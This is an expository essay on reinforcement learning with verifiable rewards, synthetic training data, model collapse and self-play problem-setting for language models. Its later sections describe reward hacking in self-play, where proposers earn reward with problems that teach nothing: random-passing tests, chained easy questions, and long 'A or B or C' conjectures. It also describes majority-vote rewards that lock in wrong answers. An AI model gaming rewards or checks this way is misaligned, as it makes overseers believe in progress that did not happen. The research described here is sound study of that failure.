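GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces, so it has nothing to reinforce when every rollout fails. This raises the suspicion that RLVR only makes a model choose on its first try solutions that the base model would have found after many tries.

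Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 80% of the time and the second never.

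| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

Training makes the model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. With one attempt per problem, it does far better than it did before training, but with 256 attempts it does far worse.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Across several model families, tests and training algorithms, the trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as *k* grew. Given about a thousand attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved every problem that its trained version solved, plus four more. They also read solutions to hard problems to make sure that the base models had not just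 guessed the number. They concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models.

One objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. They regularly replaced the reference copy so that the penalty for drifting from it did not hold the model near its starting point. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded almost every time. In mathematics, where the original model was already strong, pass@*k* at high *k* often barely changed or fell. So both teams could be right about different problems. The original model in *ProRL* had also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it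 had more to build on than an ordinary base model.

Two more controlled experiments help explain the split. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised, and could partly handle longer chains. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so that exactly what they had seen was known. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems lay just beyond what pretraining had covered, but not when pretraining had already covered them thoroughly or when they were much too hard.

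*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) describes a method that applies that lesson. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems and harder ones, and finishes with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that training that includes RLVR can extend a model's range. The new ideas came from the teacher, though, so the result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger model could add abilities that RLVR did not.

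The distinction between creating and sharpening also weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is less than one in a billion, so no realistic number of attempts will help. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 13%. The training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but it has made the whole task feasible. A long proof is roughly like this, although its author can go back and fix mistakes. The objection of Yue and colleagues remains serious for problems that depend on a single idea the model would never have had.

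### Returns to more computing power

Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token. RLVR gives it one pass or fail for a rollout that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. In the units of information theory, a result with pass rate *p* carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25% and 0.08 at 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) makes this point in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than a bit about the next word in a web page, so the comparison doesn't settle how useful the training is, but it does help explain why it consumes so much computing power.

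The most careful public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that performance on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems follows an S-shaped curve,

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> / *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

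where *C* is the computing power spent, *R*<sub>0</sub> the pass rate at the start, *A* the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> the amount that gets the model halfway there, and *B* the steepness of the climb. To take invented numbers, let the pass rate start at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, *C*<sub>mid</sub> at 10,000 chip-hours and *B* at 1. The model reaches 45% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The second tenfold increase buys very little.

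The curve was regular enough for Khatri and colleagues to predict the outcome of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part. Some changes to the training method changed the ceiling, while others only got the model to the same ceiling sooner. A larger model had a higher ceiling. A lab whose progress has flattened out on one model and one set of problems can therefore still make progress by changing either, but the existing curve is little help in predicting the new ceiling.

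Ord is more pessimistic. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models and estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model think 100 times as long. He thinks much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use long thinking, which the developer or customer must pay for on every task. The estimate is rough because it rests on a few charts, and the training chart did not give absolute amounts of computing power.

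His point about cost is stronger. Reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of the cost of training a model. DeepSeek said the training that produced R1 cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model, so even a tenfold increase would have been affordable. By July 2025, the AI company xAI said its model Grok 4 had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make the total computing power five and a half times as large. Ord estimated that companies had already scaled up this training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of a model, and that they could not afford another increase of that size.

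The proofs of 2026 came after both analyses and are much stronger than a reader of Ord would probably have predicted. A larger base model, better problems or longer thinking could each account for some of the progress, so the proofs don't show that Ord misjudged the returns to reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that it set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem partly because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model, and the agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

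## Can a model learn from text that models wrote?

The models that learned to write proofs were first trained on an enormous amount of human text. Developers are running short of good human text, so they now use models to write some of their training data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code for Arcee's Trinity models. That is more than half as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train the base model behind R1.

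The methods that successfully train a model on model-written text bring in something from elsewhere, which may be a human document, a stronger model, a check or extra computation. Without that addition, a second model seems to gain nothing that the first one lacked, because a model can only write what it has already learned.

### Rephrasing human documents

In the most common method, a model rewrites a web page as cleaner prose, a tutorial, a table, or questions and answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about the method's origins and its answer. The facts all come from the original page.

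Training on a second wording of a fact helps because models are bad at using facts that appear in only one form. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model trained on the same wording of a fact, even 100 times, often couldn't answer questions about it. When the wording varied, the model could retrieve the fact.

Yu and Xiong measured how much rewriting helps when text is scarce. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text suited to their size. They also trained a small generator to rewrite that text, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and coverage of what the main model had not yet learned. Measured by the amount of fresh human text needed for the same benefit, the rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simply repeating the original text. At the two larger model sizes, the rewrites beat an equivalent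 amount of fresh human text, although Yu and Xiong caution that this comparison is not like for like.

A model that rewrites a page needn't know much, since the page supplies the facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested generators from 135 million to 27 billion parameters and found little consistent benefit above 1 billion. Variety in the output mattered more than the generator's size. When asked for maths problems, Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but in a larger check 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions, yet models learned more from its untidy output.

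### Writing textbooks and exercises

A developer can also give a model just a topic and ask for a textbook chapter. With no source document, the model draws the content from what it learned in training, including mistakes.

For *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them from good web pages. When the other half came from Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, the average score on 14 benchmarks was 47.1%. The score was 46.7% when the other half was plain summaries of the same web pages, and 45.5% when it was the web pages repeated. Most of Cosmopedia's benefit therefore seems to come from packing information into fewer words, which a developer can also do by summarizing web pages.

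Exercises are more useful when they start from a document. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and had a model turn them into questions. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score from 40.24 to 50.16 on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The exercises made the model better at recalling facts that people had already recorded.

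### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). Makers of open models often do this. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes new training data written partly by stronger open models. The training data for *EngGPT2* (2026) includes questions with step-by-step solutions from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

The teacher's knowledge is new to the student, so distillation can help a lab catch up. It helps the lab with the best model less, because that lab has no better model to copy, but the lab can still train its own teachers. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models for Nemotron 3 Ultra, then used them to guide a single general model, token by token, on its own attempts. The specialists' extra skill came from targeted training, and distillation combined those skills in one model.

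### Keeping the answers that pass a check

A model can learn from its own text if there is a way to separate good text from bad. The developer samples many answers to a problem, keeps those that pass a check, and trains the model on them as ordinary text. This resembles RLVR, except that the developer discards the failed answers instead of training the model to make them less likely.

Information theory gives a measure of what the check contributes. If the pass rate is *p*, the kept answers differ from the model's usual output by

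−log₂ *p*

bits each. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%, although at 1% the model needs about 100 attempts for every answer kept. If everything passes, the check contributes nothing.

A poor check lets errors through. While training the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia found that its quality classifier had been giving high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia keeps synthetic translations into Indian languages only if they pass a quality check, and people review a sample to improve the prompts and checks.

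A model can also produce better text than usual by using more computation. For instance, R1-Zero became more accurate when it took the most common of several answers. Training on such answers could teach a model to reach them on the first attempt, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects longer thinking to become a source of better training data as AI overtakes the experts who now supply it. But the most common answer may be wrong, and more thinking won't necessarily reveal the error.

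### Model collapse

In July 2024, a paper in *Nature* made many people doubt that models could keep learning from text that models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models learns mainly from the text of the one before. They described a process they called model collapse, in which rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

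The simplest case is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with *n* samples the fit comes out slightly too narrow on average:

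E[new variance] = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, near 13%, while a few runs that keep much more of their variance raise the average.

Correcting the 1% bias doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with unbiased estimates, the variance eventually goes to zero and the mean drifts away from its true value, because each generation learns from the previous one's sampling errors. Rare items are especially likely to be lost. Something that makes up 0.5% of the data has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it.

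They also tested a real language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned the first generation on Wikipedia articles and each later generation on the previous one's versions of those articles. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The first model scored 34 on real articles. Later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse when they saw no original data. When each generation kept a random 10% of the originals and trained for longer, the damage was minor.

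That second result anticipated the main reply. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that earlier studies mostly threw away the old data at each generation, whereas in practice developers add new data to what they already have. They analysed linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next fit. If synthetic data replace the old data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first fit. If they accumulate alongside the real data, it is

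1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The error stays bounded because earlier data dilutes each new batch. By generation *i*, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the pool, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/*i* as much. Because the error is squared, the batch adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², and these contributions have a finite sum. Growing the dataset isn't enough on its own. If each generation trains only on a larger synthetic set from its predecessor, the contributions shrink as 1/*i*, and their sum grows without limit.

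| Generations | Replace | Larger, all synthetic (approx.) | Add to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. Replacing the old data with model-written text made predictions steadily worse, while adding the new text to the old data left them as good or better. The stories used as real data were themselves written by OpenAI's models, for children. For images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still seemed to vanish.

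The reply shows that the damage can be limited. It doesn't show that training on a model's own samples helps, since error in the regression is lowest before any synthetic data are added, as one would expect when the samples bring in nothing new. Unlike both papers' experiments, rephrasing and filtered sampling do bring in something new. Collapse is therefore a poor guide to what they can do, though it is still a good reason to keep the original human text.

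### Natural, synthetic or mixed

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public comparison of natural and model-written training text. The researchers, at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted unseen text. Training only on web pages rephrased by a model was no better than training on ordinary web pages, and training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse. With a large training budget, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

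These were single rounds of training, so they can't rule out a slow decline over many generations. The natural text was also unfiltered, which makes it easy to improve on.

BeyondWeb, a dataset of rephrased web pages from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, has a similar problem. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 63.7% on benchmarks after 180 billion tokens, against 56.6% for one trained on lightly curated web text, and it matched the weaker model's final score 7.7 times faster. Part of that gain probably comes from choosing better pages to rephrase. A smaller experiment by the company is more convincing because it used good web pages throughout. Training on 20 billion tokens of natural text gave 46.2%, while 10 billion natural tokens plus 10 billion from BeyondWeb gave 50.4%.

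Niklaus and colleagues tested four formats on a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens. The best natural dataset scored 13.77 on their average of 12 benchmarks.

| Format of the rewrites | Synthetic only | Half natural |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing synthetic text with natural text helped every time. Models trained on synthetic text did well on factual knowledge and reading comprehension but fell behind on everyday common sense, and adding natural text restored it.

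In a further test, scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the text was synthetic, about double the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The results may differ because the teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict mostly human-written text, so a model scores worse if it drifts away from human style. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions, and text rewritten in question form resembles those questions. They warn that some of their gain may reflect this resemblance.

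Rewriting training text doesn't always help. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of data for Steerling-8B, each used for 10 billion tokens late in training. The average scores were 0.440 with real pages, 0.441 with question-and-answer rewrites of the same pages, and 0.439 with a mixture. The developers chose the real pages, which did best on knowledge and mathematics.

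Reports on larger open models describe what developers do but seldom show how much the synthetic text contributes. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of its last 5 trillion. Yandex's new data mixture in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) raised an average score from 63.0 to 67.0 in a test on 2 trillion tokens, but the company changed the whole mixture at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports repeating synthetic text several times while leaving out a large pool of medium-quality web pages. Its developers evidently considered repeated high-quality rewrites more useful than mediocre original pages. All three models still learned from a great deal of human text.

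### What rewriting can't add

Of Davidson's three kinds of shortage, synthetic text is best at relieving a shortage of quantity. Nvidia got 2.1 trillion new tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano by rephrasing web pages just below its top quality grade. Synthetic text often helps with quality too. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a set of good pages with rewrites of poor ones, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99, even though the original poor pages had scored 8.83.

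Gaps in coverage are harder to fill with model-written text. Models can translate text into a missing language or rewrite it in a missing style, such as conversation, which DatologyAI estimates makes up less than 2.7% of web text. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), training on translated text alone gave the lowest scores, but the best mixture included it. Still, a Hindi translation of an English page doesn't cover subjects that only Hindi speakers have written about.

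Adding Nvidia's legal data raised a small model's average on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. Nvidia made the data largely from existing court decisions, regulations and contracts. It could not have used this method to teach a model how a particular firm decides which clauses to give up in a negotiation, because the firm has probably never written that down. A model could invent a plausible account, but rewriting it many times would not make it true.

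Checks can fill some of these gaps. Running a program shows what it does, even if nobody has recorded it, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem that no person has proved. No such test exists for the firm's habits, so a model can learn them only from recordings or deployment.

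## Can a language model set its own problems?

A model that writes programs can produce any number of questions whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning needs such a supply because people are slow to write new problems. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to get models to set their own problems through self-play between a proposer and a solver.

These loops have improved models without users and with less human help than usual. But so far the gains have tended to level off, often because the proposer can earn its reward with problems that do little to improve the solver.

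### Absolute Zero: a model and a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model both roles and had it practise on short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Take a program that returns the second-largest number in a list:

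- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input 4, 9, 2, and predicts the output, which is 4.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output 4, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tries that program on other inputs, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

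For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output, so the proposer can set a problem without knowing the answer. The interpreter also discards programs that crash, use risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The proposer's instructions include a few earlier tasks and a request for something different, to encourage variety.

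The solver attempts each task several times. If a share *s* of the attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 1 − *s* when 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 when *s* is 0 or 1

This seems to favour the hardest problems that the solver can manage at all. But a handful of attempts can't distinguish a very hard problem from an impossible one. With eight attempts at a problem whose true pass rate is *p*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>:

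| True pass rate | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Those problems are also useful to the solver because its attempts at them include both successes and failures.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code. The best of the comparison models trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6, although several of them scored higher in mathematics. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

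The "zero" in the name applies only to the practice stage, since the Qwen models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Self-play raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from about 40 to 47, the same score as Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On these tests, self-play roughly matched ordinary post-training without the human examples, but did not surpass it.

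### R-Zero: a vote instead of a verifier

An interpreter can only check what a program can compute. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier with a vote so that a model can set itself questions in ordinary language. The solver answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. This assumes that right answers tend to agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

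R-Zero uses two copies of the same base model, a challenger and a solver. They train in turns, with one frozen while the other learns, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains. The challenger's reward depends on *p*<sub>1</sub>, the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the formula:

*r* = 1 − 2 |*p*<sub>1</sub> − ½|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree, and zero when all of them do. A penalty discourages repetition. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 are near copies of one another, each loses 0.2.

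The *R-Zero* project page gives average mathematics scores for each round of training:

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| With an untrained challenger | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The larger model could get about half of its total gain with an untrained challenger. General reasoning scores also rose, though the smaller model's overall average fell slightly in the third round.

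The majority answers used as the solver's labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. According to VentureBeat, they were right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a much stronger model's answers. The wrong labels probably help to explain why progress slowed.

Training on the majority vote makes a model worse if the vote is usually wrong from the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained this way on problems from the 2025 AIME. Nearly all its majority answers were wrong. As training went on, its answers became almost unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

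*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a gap between the reward from voting and the reward from true answers as the sign of reward hacking. The test is sensible but needs the true answers, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary. A lab could at least keep a small set of questions with known answers to run the test.

### Planting bugs in real software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a training loop with no outside material can't teach a model much beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. In their thought experiment, a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python and still know little about how large programs work. The researchers, most of them at Meta, instead let a 32-billion-parameter model practise on real software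 projects.

The model first explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It then breaks the code by deleting substantial parts or undoing past improvements recorded in the project's history, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passed the tests, that the damaged code fails some of them, and that every altered file contributes to the bug.

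The same model, with different instructions, then has to repair the project. It has access to the removed tests, which show what the repaired code must do, but not to the project's history, which contains the original code. A repair succeeds if all the tests pass. The code from a failed repair becomes the starting point for another problem, which gives the model bugs that resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

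Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a comparison model that practised on the same projects with human-written or human-curated problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the model had learned something more general than how to fix bugs it had introduced itself.

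How much the solver learned depended on the instructions for planting bugs. It learned least when the researchers just asked for bugs, because the model tended to make trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking the model to delete code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past improvements worked best. Practising on a saved collection of bugs from earlier runs was worse than continually making new ones.

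Adjusting the difficulty of the bugs made little difference. The reward for a valid bug has the same shape as Absolute Zero's and peaks at the same pass rate, but a simpler reward for any valid bug worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy success rate from eight attempts gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard. The benefit came largely from a stream of varied, valid bugs that changed as the model did.

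Self-play replaced the people who write practice problems, but the method still depends on human-written code. It needs working projects with tests, and the best version also uses the record of how programmers improved them. None of this required users of the model, so the result is better evidence that a lab can do without deployment than that it can do without human data.

### How a proposer can succeed without teaching

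AlphaZero's opponent could make a game harder only by playing better, because the rules fixed what counted as a win. A proposer has more freedom because it chooses the problem. Wei and colleagues show that a proposer can use this freedom to earn the highest possible reward while the solver learns nothing.

In their setting, the simplest trick would be to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Banning random tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a test could pass or fail according to some arbitrary calculation on the text of the solver's code. Wei and colleagues think that even a very capable model may not find such tricks if it isn't aware of its own situation.

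A narrower version of the problem is more likely in practice. A proposer could set only long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improved, or it could join many easy questions into one. If the solver gets each question right 90% of the time, joining 13 of them gives a pass rate of about 25%, which is close to the ideal. Once the solver reaches 95% on each question, joining 27 gives the same pass rate. The proposer keeps earning nearly the maximum, but the solver gets no new kinds of problem. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer a tunnel-vision challenger.

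They therefore recommend keeping self-play shallow. The proposer should work from a large and varied collection of real material, and training shouldn't move it far from its original instructions. This is almost the opposite of the lesson from Go, where continued self-play made the program stronger. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's language skills unless the model keeps learning from current human language. Otherwise it may develop private conventions, as groups of agents did in Diplomacy.

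### Filtering the problems

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of such a loop keeps it from breaking down, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output in 16 separate attempts. A filter admits a problem to training only if the program runs and gives the same output twice.

They compared training with and without this filter, and varied both rewards. The solver's reward depended on either the true output or how many of its answers agreed. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14.

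| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| True output | Claimed output | not tested | 0.006 |
| Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.007 |

Even a solver that never learned the true outputs improved greatly with the filter, but every version without it ended up far worse than the untrained model.

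Rewarding agreement can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose six of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other six all differ. Each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that give its answer, so the common wrong answer earns 0.375 and the right one 0.25. Training strengthens the wrong answer most, so its lead grows until all 16 attempts agree and earn the maximum reward of 1. GRPO compares attempts only with one another, so once they all earn the same reward, nothing pushes the model back towards the right answer. In the unfiltered runs with an agreement reward, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0 within about 200 steps.

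Ambiguous programs made this easier. Some Python programs print the items of a set in an order that can change from run to run, so they have no single right output, but the solver can still settle on one and give it every time. Pu and colleagues found that bad problems earned higher rewards than good ones, so the reward did not reduce the bad problems' influence on training.

Rewarding the true output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the training pool filled with programs whose output varied, so the recorded answer was partly due to chance. Pu and colleagues confirmed this with a tiny artificial language in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. In that language, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53 without any filter, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18.

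A leaky filter can do damage that a lab would have little warning of if it watched only its test scores. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a leak of 20%, but only 0.004 with a leak of 40%.

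The strict filter prevented collapse, but it didn't keep the model improving. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver went back over old ones, and levelled off at around step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool. Loosening the filter didn't help, because there were too few new problems at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

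These experiments used a small model and very simple tasks, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other systems. The failure of agreement is likely more general, since it doesn't depend on Python.

### A guide for the proposer

Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford tried to get past the plateau by giving the proposer a target (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). They began with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, from school to undergraduate level, and measured how many the system could eventually prove. All three roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

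For each statement that the solver hasn't yet proved, a conjecturer writes a related but simpler one. The solver makes eight attempts at both, and Lean checks the proofs. A third model, the guide, scores how relevant the new statement is to its target and how clearly the conjecturer has put it. The conjecturer's reward is

*R* = *R*<sub>solve</sub> × *R*<sub>guide</sub>

where *R*<sub>solve</sub> is 1 − *s* for a statement that the solver proves in a share *s* of its attempts. It is zero if every attempt fails, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. If the solver succeeds twice in eight attempts, *R*<sub>solve</sub> is 0.75. A guide score of 0.9 then gives a reward of 0.675, while a score of 0.2 gives only 0.15. Because the two parts multiply, a problem of ideal difficulty earns little if it is irrelevant or messy.

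Bailey and colleagues ran training for much longer than earlier studies. They fitted the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and estimated that their method would eventually solve 7% more of the problems than their best version of plain reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts. The new method solved almost 10% of those, although it took 8 million attempts.

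After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version solved in four attempts per problem. The result is striking for a model about a hundredth of the size, but the conditions were very unequal. The large model had no practice on these problems. The small one had made nearly 1,900 attempts for every problem on the list, counting its attempts at the invented ones, and it got credit for anything it proved along the way. The comparison shows that long practice can substitute for size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the small model had become better at mathematics in general.

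Without the guide, the conjecturer's problems got worse. After about 4 million attempts, it increasingly produced statements with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". More than 80% of its conclusions eventually took this form, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and they were nearly ten times as long. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of the alternatives, so much of the difficulty lies in sorting through them. The solver had far more solvable problems to practise on than with the guide, but made less progress on the original problems.

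Even so, the guide helped only modestly. The estimated final solve rate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1%. The targets seem to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both the targets and the guide, the conjecturer still produced plenty of difficult problems, but the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning. When they kept the targets but froze the conjecturer, much as AlphaProof does, the result fell in between, because the solver soon learned to solve all the problems the fixed conjecturer could produce.

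The solver can lose variety too. One common training method made it almost deterministic, so nearly every problem had a pass rate of 0 or 1. The conjecturer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

People still shaped the process. Most of the targets came from a collection of existing mathematics problems that a program had translated into Lean. During a long trial run, the researchers checked the generated problems for flaws and changed the guide's instructions so that it would give problems with those flaws lower scores. They expect a guide that never learns won't be good enough for the hardest problems, where the useful intermediate steps will change as the solver improves.

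### Starting from nothing

All these systems began with a model already trained on a great deal of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes the human writing too. Its two networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language in which every string of symbols runs. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound. The learner is trained to predict the next byte, much as in ordinary pretraining.

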